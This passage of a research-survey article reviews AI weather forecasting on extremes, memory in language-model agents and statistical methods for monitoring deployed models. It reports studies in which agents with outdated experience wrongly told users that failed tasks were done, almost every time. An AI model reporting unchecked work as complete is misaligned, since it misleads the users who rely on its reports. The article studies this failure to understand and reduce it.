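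Learned ensembles also have mixed results on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. FGN forecast positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, but it underestimated the strongest winds, which ECMWF's ensemble forecast more accurately. FGN was trained first on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, and then on ECMWF's analyses. Part of its error may therefore come from accurately reproducing an error in the data.

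Better training data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its developers report that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, it predicted path, strength and size as accurately as leading operational models did in forecasts made at least a day later. This result is an average over all storms, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict a storm stronger than any in its training data.

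### How new the records were

The result for 2022 heat covers one year and one variable. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to forecast than a cyclone's winds. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out failures of extrapolation. The results show only that any such failures did not make the learned ensembles worse than ECMWF's on these records.

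Some of those records may not have been new to the models. Wessel and colleagues compared 2022 with the years up to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues used WeatherNext 2 forecasts for the same year from a version trained on data up to 2021. If that version also produced the forecasts that Wessel and colleagues tested, it could have learned from hotter days at the same places between 2018 and 2021. As in Dubai, a local record may also resemble weather that the model has learned from elsewhere. Repeating the cyclone-removal experiment with a modern ensemble would be a much harder test, but nobody in these studies did so.

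The learned models also still depend on physical models. All those in the 2022 heat comparison started their forecasts from ECMWF's analyses, which combine new observations with a physical model's forecast, and they had trained on data made in a similar way. A weather service that switched off its physical model would need another source of starting conditions and training data. Some new models forecast directly from observations, but Wessel and colleagues tested none of them.

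## Software agents that reuse lessons from earlier tasks

Software agents can store what they learn as text, whereas a learned weather model stores it in numerical weights that nobody can read. These agents are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, which they call one step at a time until they finish a task. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so without some extra mechanism the agent carries nothing over from one task to the next. Developers therefore add a memory of records, notes or scripts from earlier tasks, which the program puts into the model's input when a new task arrives.

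Anyone can read this memory, much as doctors could read MYCIN's rules. But the agent often writes a lesson after a single task and may leave out why the method worked.

### From one task to the next

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. Suppose a user asks an agent for the date of a customer's first order in an online shop.

1. **Attempt.** The agent opens the list of orders, sees only recent ones, and finds the oldest on the last page.
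2. **Judge.** A language model reads the request and the record of the agent's steps, then labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
3. **Distil.** The model writes a few short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself, such as "go to the last page of a list before naming the earliest item". After a failure, it writes a warning.
4. **Store.** The program adds the notes to the collection and leaves the older ones as they are.
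5. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, the program looks for the most similar earlier requests and fetches their notes.
6. **Apply.** The program inserts those notes into the model's instructions, and the agent begins the new task.

The judging step has the same weakness as Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, because no outside source confirms the result. If the shop lists its newest orders last, the agent in the example gives the wrong date, and a judge that also assumes the newest come first will approve it.

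Retrieval has a different weakness. It selects notes by how similar the requests are, without checking whether the notes still hold. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), points out that outdated knowledge can still closely match a request in meaning and often fails without any obvious sign.

### Histories, notes and scripts

The simplest memory is a full history of every action and its result, but it is long, and most of it is irrelevant to the next task. Written notes are shorter and can apply to more tasks, but they omit the evidence behind them. A script that the agent can rerun saves the most work, but it hard-codes every detail of how a tool worked when the agent wrote the script.

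Ouyang and colleagues compared several forms on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The "workflows" in the table are written step-by-step routines taken from successful tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | Full histories | Workflows | ReasoningBank notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
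| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

The notes added 5 to 8 percentage points and slightly reduced the number of steps per task. Part of the gain may come from the warnings that ReasoningBank writes after failures, which the workflows lack, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons' form.

Other researchers got less favourable results with ReasoningBank. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, alongside Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which maintains a "playbook" of strategies. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 78.4% without memory to 85.1% with ReasoningBank and 97.8% with ACE. On simulated science experiments, average progress was 66.9% both without memory and with ReasoningBank, and 91.9% with ACE. These figures are weak evidence against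 ReasoningBank, because Zeng and colleagues were comparing these methods with a system of their own and had to adapt some of them to the tests. They do show that a gain on one set of tasks may not appear on another.

Agents did better with full histories than with notes in a test where common sense was a poor guide. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. The table gives their average normalised scores.

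| Model | No memory | Full histories | Workflows | ReasoningBank notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 45.3 |

With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each game, did better than full histories, averaging 51.3. Still, full histories beat notes in these games, the reverse of the result on WebArena. This is probably because the first explanation an agent writes down in a game is often wrong, and the full history lets it reconsider. On an ordinary website, the first explanation is usually good enough, and the rest of the history is a distraction.

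### How stored errors spread

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new request closely resembles one in memory, the agent's output usually closely resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. This is why memory helps, but agents also follow wrong records. If the agent then stores its new wrong output, later tasks have two bad examples to follow.

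Researchers tested three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in its memory, and the researchers then varied which finished tasks they added.

| What the program stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
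| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks with correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. For the last row, the researchers simulated careful human review by comparing each result with the known answer. Few real users have such answers, so the third row is more realistic for most users. The results in that row were mixed, because the driving agent still did worse than it had with its original records.

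The language model that approved the health-record tasks added 1,781 records to the memory, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, which means at least 1,000 of the new records were wrong. Accuracy was still almost twice as high as with the original memory, so even a poor filter can be useful.

A simplified example shows what the filter does. Suppose an agent gets 70% of tasks right the first time it meets them, and afterwards copies whatever it has stored for that kind of task. If it stores everything, it will go on making the same mistake on 30% of the kinds. Now add a judge that approves 90% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones. The share of approved results that are correct is

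0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.63 ÷ 0.75 = 84%.

The agent will now repeat mistakes on 16% of the kinds of task it has stored. Without memory, it would still have failed 30% of the time, but a second attempt might have succeeded.

Real agents also retrieve records of tasks that look like the current one but need different answers, so even a correct record can mislead them. Xiong and colleagues reduced this problem by deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. Deletion and selective storage together raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with simply letting the memory grow.

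### When a correct lesson goes out of date

A lesson that an agent has stored may become wrong when a tool changes. To study this, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a small calendar, task list and mail program, each with two versions that differed in one detail. One group of agents completed a task and then received a similar one on the same version. A second group received the similar task on the other version, and a third group received only the final task.

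In one run, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting with Frank and Paul. It put their names in the required "attendees" field, and the calendar saved the event correctly. The calendar then switched to a version that called the field "guests". Nobody announced the change, but the tool definition, a list of the calendar's fields that the agent receives with each task, showed the new name.

The user next asked for a 60-minute "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent again put their names under "attendees". The calendar ignored the unknown field, saved the event with no participants and returned a success response, so the agent told the user that the event was scheduled. Without the earlier task, the same model used the correct field, "guests", and got everything right. This case is a change of relation, because the same request now requires a different field.

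Xu and colleagues cite a study in which four out of five production services ignored an unknown field without returning an error message. They also found that the to-do service Todoist and programs that connect to it differ in whether they treat priority 1 as the highest or the lowest.

On average, outdated experience was worse than none, whether the documentation was complete or incomplete. Incomplete documentation might list priority as a whole number from 1 to 4 but omit which end was urgent. In these tests, the user had explained the numbering in the earlier request but not in the final one.

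| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Names or values of fields, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Names or values of fields, in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

Agents without experience reached 63% in the first row by guessing. They always succeeded when a service numbered January as month 1, but only 40% of the time when it numbered January as month 0. Experience removed the need to guess, so it was very useful while it remained valid. After a change, every agent with outdated experience started with the old meaning, and the 23% that succeeded corrected the mistake afterwards.

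Users would rarely have known that a run had failed, because the agent reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation.

### Why the agents missed the change

The agents could search the current documentation, but those with experience did so much less often. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making an entry. When the meaning of a number had changed, 70% of them did. No more than 6% of agents with experience searched it before making an entry in any of these tests.

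The agents' written reasoning gave little warning either, since they referred to the earlier task about equally often whether their experience was valid or outdated. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote, "I could search docs again, but I already know the format", which could have come from either kind of run.

Agents did worse the more outdated experience they had. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. Documentation searches fell from 4% to zero. If the service had stayed the same, ten successes would have been a better reason than one to trust the old method, but all ten came from the old version and contained no information about the new one.

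Xu and colleagues also tried different ways of storing the experience. For this test, they changed the tasks so that the agent needed something from the earlier task, such as the names of a review panel's members, so agents with no experience almost always failed.

| Form of memory | Success, valid experience | Success, outdated experience | First entries in the old format after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
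| Conversation history | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| A file of notes | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| The three best-matching notes | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| A script with a note | 91% | 61% | 71% |

The agents nearly always carried over the right names but often put them in the wrong field. Notes did less damage than histories or scripts, and agents that had only notes searched the documentation more often. Full histories worked better in Li and colleagues' games, where the hidden rules usually stayed the same and the difficulty was finding them. Here the old rule had been correct but no longer applied, and agents could easily copy a complete example of it.

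### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies, including the obvious one of telling the agent that the service had changed, always with the outdated experience still in the conversation. They counted how many times the program called the language model during the task. An agent with valid experience needed about three calls.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
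|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 and 4.8 |
| Notice of the update, with a version number | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
| Same instruction, next to the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 and 5.1 |
| Service returns the saved record after each entry | 79% | not tested | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 and 10.6 |

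(Where the last column has two figures, the second is for incomplete documentation.)

The notice hardly helped, even though it referred the agent to the documentation for details. The standing instruction made matters worse. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones, perhaps because they had already looked once. Placing the same words next to the request made every agent search, which solved the problem if the documentation contained the answer but was nearly useless if it didn't. It also made agents with valid experience use 3.6 calls instead of 2.9 and read 40% more input when nothing had changed.

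When documentation was incomplete, only reading back the result helped much. An agent that sets a task to priority 1 and then finds it saved as "Lowest" can tell without documentation that the number was wrong. Agents that read back their results made more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. Checking a random sample of finished tasks would take fewer calls and could still reveal that a service had changed, but failed tasks outside the sample would stay uncorrected.

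Having the service return the saved record takes less work, but it only helps if the agent acts on what it receives. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the returned record was visibly wrong and the agent made no further entry. A service could also reject unknown fields with an error, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. This should catch "attendees", but it can't catch a reversed priority scale, because 1 and 4 are allowed in both versions.

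Experience-following can even help the user. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent checked the saved event before finishing. The agents copied the check along with the outdated entry, and they succeeded 88% of the time after a change. The researchers present this mainly as a warning that studies with hand-written histories underestimate the problem, but it also suggests that a stored lesson should include the step that confirms the result.

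These percentages come from short tasks on synthetic services that changed one detail at a time. The researchers ran six models, none of them a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, in one simple program loop. Results also varied widely between models. When the tool definition showed the change, Qwen3.8-Flash always succeeded because it read back every entry, while MiniMax-M3 never read anything back and succeeded 5% of the time. A commercial agent with a built-in checking step could therefore do much better than the average here. The direction of the effect is more certain, at least for complete documentation, because the researchers had registered most of their predictions for it in advance and all of them held.

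### Twenty models in changing environments

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested a wider range of models over longer periods. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and cinema booking, with 352 tasks and 26 unannounced changes. Each application has a series of 16 to 32 tasks. Agents may save what they learn about where things are and which rules apply, and a limit on tool use prevents them from rediscovering everything each time.

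Each of 20 models went through every series twice, once with its saved experience and once with its memory cleared after each task. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much of the new information the agent had correctly recorded after the first task that a change affected.

| Model | Without experience | With experience | With experience, first task after a change | Updates recorded after that task |
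|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |
| Average of all 20 | 18.4 | 59.8 | 35.6 | 24.9% |

In ReScopeBench, experience more than tripled the average score, but much of the benefit disappeared when something changed. The average on the first task after a change was still well above the average without experience, though this comparison is rough because the two averages cover different tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, outdated experience was worse than none. The results probably differ because each change in ReScopeBench made only part of the saved experience wrong, and because agents without experience had to use their budget to explore. Agents in ReScopeBench could also detect the changes from the tools' responses.

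No model recorded more than 37.63% of the necessary updates after the first affected task. That figure may understate how careful the agents were, since one task doesn't always reveal every change. A more detailed analysis followed 487 cases in which an agent had recorded the old information correctly. Agents had recorded 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Over the same period, they kept 88% to 91% of the information that was still valid.

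An agent updating its notes has to correct what has changed and keep what is still true. Suppose a company moves its delivery files to a new folder but keeps its delivery policy. An agent may find the new folder and finish the task but leave the old location in its note, or it may rewrite the whole note and lose the policy. In either case, its score on that task would be the same as if it had updated the note properly. GPT-5.5 took more steps than usual on the first task after a change, but it tried to edit its saved experience slightly less often than before.

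These results come from simulations. Fixed programs graded the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra, one of the 20 models, judged whether the saved notes were correct. The figures for updates are therefore less reliable than the task scores.

### Linking a rule to its evidence

In Gemforge, one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. An agent using EvoTest tried one combination, which failed. It then added a rule to its instructions to avoid many other combinations that it had never tried, including one that would have worked. The agent followed the rule in later attempts, and nothing in the rule showed that it was based on a single failure.

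Agents also made mistakes when they stored what had worked but not why. In the game Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king and must infer his tastes from what he accepts. Some agents instead learned a position on the menu and kept choosing it after the menu changed. When characters, objects or layouts changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's average improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. Claude Opus 5's average fell only from 4.1 to 3.5, and in one game Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier characters to new ones.

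Li and colleagues suggest linking each learned rule to the interactions it came from, so that the agent can go back to them when a new result contradicts the rule. The idea is close to Clancey's design rationales, which recorded why somebody had written a rule and what had gone wrong before. For Gemforge, the link would lead to one failed combination, and an agent that followed it could see that the other combinations had not been ruled out.

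Li and colleagues suggest this as future work but did not test it. Zeng and colleagues tested a related system, Hippocam, which replaces old interactions with increasingly short summaries but keeps the originals so the agent can open them when a summary lacks detail. It correctly answered 41% of questions about facts that had changed over a long text, but only 27% when the researchers removed its access to the originals. This supports keeping the evidence, but the test concerned facts in a text, not rules about how to act. A direct test would give two agents the same learned rules, give only one of them links to the evidence, and compare how quickly each corrected a bad rule.

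Links of this kind should help most with rules that were too broad from the start. They would help the calendar agent less, because its rule about "attendees" was based on a real success. The date or version of that success might be a reason to doubt the rule, but when Xu and colleagues labelled agents' notes with the version of the service, the success rate after a change rose only from 72% to 77%.

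## How to measure whether a learned rule still holds when conditions change

A record of past answers, such as the calendar agents' ten successes before the change, is evidence only about the kinds of cases it covers, but for those cases it supports a definite conclusion about the error rate.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company uses a program to decide which invoices to pay, and staff check 300 of its decisions and find no mistakes. If the program were wrong on 1% of invoices, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 decisions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it lower. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

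After n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. For 300 checks with no failures, the limit is 1%, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no failures.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If all 300 invoices came from one supplier who always uses the same form, the checks are closer to one test repeated 300 times. The calculation also assumes that future invoices will come from the same mixture as the ones the staff checked.

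### Random and targeted audits

Now suppose the company buys a foreign firm whose invoices become 10% of the work. The program gets 40% of these wrong and 0.5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0445, or 4.45%.

Nobody knows this yet. If the staff audit invoices at random, the chance that they find no mistake in n audits is 0.9555ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 66 audits. If they audit only foreign invoices, the chance is 0.6ⁿ, and six audits are enough to bring it below 5%. The difference grows as foreign invoices get rarer. If they were 1% of the work, random auditing would take 334 audits, and targeted auditing would still take six.

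A mistake in a targeted audit is also better evidence that something has changed. Even before the purchase, when the error rate was 0.5%, 66 random audits would have turned up at least one mistake about 28% of the time, compared with only 3% for six targeted audits.

Targeting works only if someone suspects the right group, so a company also needs some random audits to catch changes nobody thought of. To estimate the overall error rate from both sets of audits, the staff have to weight each group by its share of the work, as in the sum above, rather than simply pool the results.

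### Estimates without fresh outcomes

Checking new cases costs money, and the right answers may not be available for months, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a rule's accuracy from the new inputs alone.

One way to test whether a rule still holds is to reweight the old test cases to match the current mix. If foreign invoices made up 1% of the old test cases and make up 10% of current invoices, each old foreign invoice counts ten times as much. This fails if the old cases included no foreign invoices, because there is nothing to reweight.

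Another method uses the program's own confidence to estimate its error rate on new cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. Suppose a program got 50 of 1,000 old cases wrong, and exactly 50 had a confidence below 0.62. If 120 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 12%. The estimate is accurate as long as the share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate, even if the cases below it aren't the ones the program got wrong. On a range of image and text data sets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

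Simply averaging a network's confidence scores works less well, because they are usually too high. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the scores separately for each possible answer, since overconfidence is often worse when some answers are much rarer than others.

A third approach measures how often two models agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. They agree on 82% of questions if their errors are independent, but on all of them if they make exactly the same errors, in which case comparing them reveals no mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by comparing a model with a blend of its own answers and those of a large outside model. This helps only where the outside model's mistakes differ from those of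 the model being tested.

### Why none of these can always work

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work out a rule's accuracy on new cases from their inputs alone for every kind of change. Even someone who knows everything about the old cases, and exactly how common each input is now, can't calculate the new accuracy without assumptions that determine how inputs relate to correct answers.

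An imaginary clinic uses a rule that classifies everyone with a fever as ill and everyone else as healthy. At first, half the patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients have a fever, compared with 30% of healthy ones. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 84%. This could be because an epidemic has made 90% of patients ill, or because the clinic now turns away most people without a fever.

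| | Before | Epidemic | Turning people away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Patients with a fever who are ill | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| Patients without a fever who are ill | 12.5% | 56% | 12.5% |
| Errors made by the rule | 20% | 12% | 23% |

No one can distinguish the last two columns using only the temperatures. Reweighting the old patients gives an error rate of 23% in both cases, which is right only if the link between fever and illness has stayed the same, and in the epidemic it has changed. If a new virus caused fevers without the illness, the error rate could be far higher with the same temperatures. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) likewise treats the problem as unsolvable when there is no limit on how the new cases can differ from the old ones.

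Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much harm the wrong assumption can do. Their model predicted which users of a music streaming service would cancel. In one scenario, less active users became more common. In another, a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of users, though their real behaviour hadn't changed. The researchers tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

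| Average error of the estimate | Users less active | Pipeline fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reweight old users | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Assume only the recorded data changed | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost perfect in the first scenario and worse than doing nothing in the second. After the fault, zero activity no longer meant that a user had lost interest, but reweighting still treated it that way. The method in the last row matches each new user with an old one and keeps the old user's outcome, so it made the opposite mistake.

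Leest and colleagues suggest recording faults in the pipeline as they happen, then reproducing them in old data with known outcomes. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. Someone must first identify the cause of the change, which isn't possible from the data alone.

### Drift alarms

Methods that use real outcomes need fewer assumptions. A drift alarm compares a program's recent error rate with its original one. Many changes in the inputs do no harm, so *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposed an alarm that responds only when errors increase. It goes off when

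observed error − margin > original error + its own margin + tolerance.

The margins allow for chance. Suppose a program got 5% of 1,000 test cases wrong. A standard formula gives the original error a margin of √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points, at 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm goes off only when the left-hand side exceeds 11.3%. Other formulas give smaller margins, but an alarm based on few cases will always be slow to detect a modest decline.

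The margin on the left also has to allow for repeated checking. If someone runs a fresh test every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days is 64%. The 2021 method widens the margin so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks.

The alarm uses the average error since the program went into use, which can hide a recent problem. If a program gets 5% of its first 900 cases wrong and 25% of the next 100, the average rises only to 7%.

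True outcomes are often scarce, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with answers from another model. Suppose a program gets 6% of 10,000 new cases wrong, judged by the other model's answers. Staff also check 200 cases by hand and find that the program's error rate on them is 5% by the other model's answers but 9% by the true ones. Adding this difference of 4 percentage points to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

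This estimate is right on average even if the other model is poor, because the hand-checked cases correct the model's bias. This works only if those cases are a fair sample of current cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that needs no fresh outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues object that such alarms depend on assumptions about the program's calibration that are hard to check.

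### Adaptive conformal inference

Besides raising an alarm for people to act on, a program can adjust its stated uncertainty automatically. Suppose a shop forecasts its daily sales, and 90% of its past forecasts were within 12 units of actual sales. If it forecasts 200, it can give a range of 188 to 212. This is a simple form of conformal prediction, and the range will contain actual sales about 90% of the time as long as future days resemble past ones.

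Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped that condition. Their method widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, using the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the miss rate the user will accept, αₜ is the setting used to choose the range at time t, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005, controls how fast the method reacts.

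If the target is 10% misses and the setting starts at 0.1, one miss lowers the setting to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955. The next range is then wide enough to cover 90.45% of past errors instead of 90%. A success would instead raise the setting from 0.1 to 0.1005, so nine successes cancel one miss. After 23 misses in a row from the start, the setting falls below zero and the range becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't fall outside it.

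This is why the method's guarantee holds for any change, including a change of relation. With these settings, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 181/T. That limit is about 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts, but after 100 forecasts it is 181 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the 2020 American presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties, ordered from the east coast to Hawaii. Ranges with a fixed setting missed far too often when the count moved into a new time zone, but the adaptive ranges stayed close to the target miss rate throughout.

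The guarantee covers only the average over a long period. A shop's ranges could be right every time for nine months and wrong every time in the tenth, and still miss only 10% overall. The guarantee also allows ranges too wide to be useful.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The original method also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast. But a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains, and of a loan default months after it lent the money.

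*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies the same update rule with a fixed delay. With a delay of five steps, the first outcome adjusts the sixth range, the second adjusts the seventh, and so on. In effect, the method runs five separate sequences, each updated with a fifth of the outcomes. A long-run guarantee still holds, but it weakens as the delay grows.

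How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors remain informative. A ten-step delay is long if errors stop resembling each other after three steps, but short if they stay similar for a hundred. In simulations, the ratio between the delay and that period explained the results well for one common type of data and less well for two others.

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so its repayment records cover only the people its rule approved. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found in simulations that ignoring missing outcomes could make a medical model look up to 20% worse than it was at telling apart patients with different outcomes.

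The remedy there was to make some decisions at random, so that the probability of seeing each outcome is known. A bank could approve a random one in 20 of the applicants its rule would reject, and count each of them 20 times to represent the whole group. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would find out whether rejecting such people was still right. It would be unethical to make some decisions this way, such as how to care for the asthmatic pneumonia patients.

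Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without treatment, and doctors treat them all and save 30. The records then show that only 10 of the 100 got worse. A drift alarm might treat the other 90 warnings as mistakes, and the better the treatment works, the worse the program looks. (With sepsis alerts, the bias can run the other way, because the doctor's response helps to make a patient count as a case.)

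*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) notes that statisticians can correct for treatment if they model its effect. It adds that monitoring can instead aim to limit how many patients a faulty program affects, even if nobody can measure its accuracy exactly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers lenders, schools and courts that face both problems, since they see outcomes only for people they accept and their decisions influence how those people behave.

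### Predicting errors from inside the model

All these methods test the program without examining how it works inside. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing how a model solves a task can reveal which answers will be wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks: checking whether a price lies between two limits, identifying which person a sentence refers to, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction.

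The researchers first located the part of the model's internal activity that carries an important intermediate result, such as whether a price is above the lower limit. To test the model's answer to a new question, they copied this activity from the new question into the model's processing of old questions it had answered correctly. Suppose an old question asks whether $6 lies between $8 and $12, and the price in the new question is above its lower limit. After the copy, the answer to the old question should change from no to yes. If the answers reliably change as expected, the model has probably used its usual method on the new question, and its answer is probably right. The researchers call this test counterfactual simulation.

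They compared it with the model's own confidence and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise right and wrong answers from the model's internal activity. The scores below are AUCs for the price task, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the currency changed, from dollars to liras.

| Method | Dollars | Liras |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.79 | 0.63 |
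| Probe at the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was best on familiar questions but lost most of its usefulness when the currency sign changed. It had presumably learned features that correlated with correct answers in dollars but did not help produce them. Across ten such changes, including typos, other languages and distracting text, counterfactual simulation did best on eight and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

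Counterfactual simulation needs a researcher who already knows roughly how the model solves the task, and each test takes many extra runs of the model. On the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, confidence did about as well as counterfactual simulation when the questions were familiar. More fundamentally, none of the ten changes altered the right answer. For example, changing the currency doesn't affect whether a price of 7 lies between 3 and 9. But if a to-do service reverses its priority scale, an agent can follow its usual procedure perfectly and still be wrong, and counterfactual simulation would not detect the error.

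Later results on computer code were less encouraging. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge, with a single yes or no, whether each was correct. The models judged poorly, with 57% to 74% accuracy when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally. The researchers then tried to predict which verdicts were right. Their methods included value probing, a technique from the 2025 study that needs less computation and reads the important part of the activity without copying it anywhere.

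| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | Qwen3-Coder, new test set | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language | gpt-oss, new test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

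When the programming language changed between Python, C++ and Java, both methods from the 2025 study performed better than the probe for Qwen3-Coder, but neither had a clear advantage for gpt-oss. After training on programming puzzles, all three trained methods scored at or below chance on practical tasks for Qwen3-Coder. Where the methods did succeed, they did so mostly by identifying problems that the model judged badly. At picking out the wrong verdicts on a single problem, the trained methods scored only about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language.

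### When to abstain or hand over

An error estimate is useful if it changes who makes the decision. A program should hand a case to a slower, more dependable method when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the slower method.

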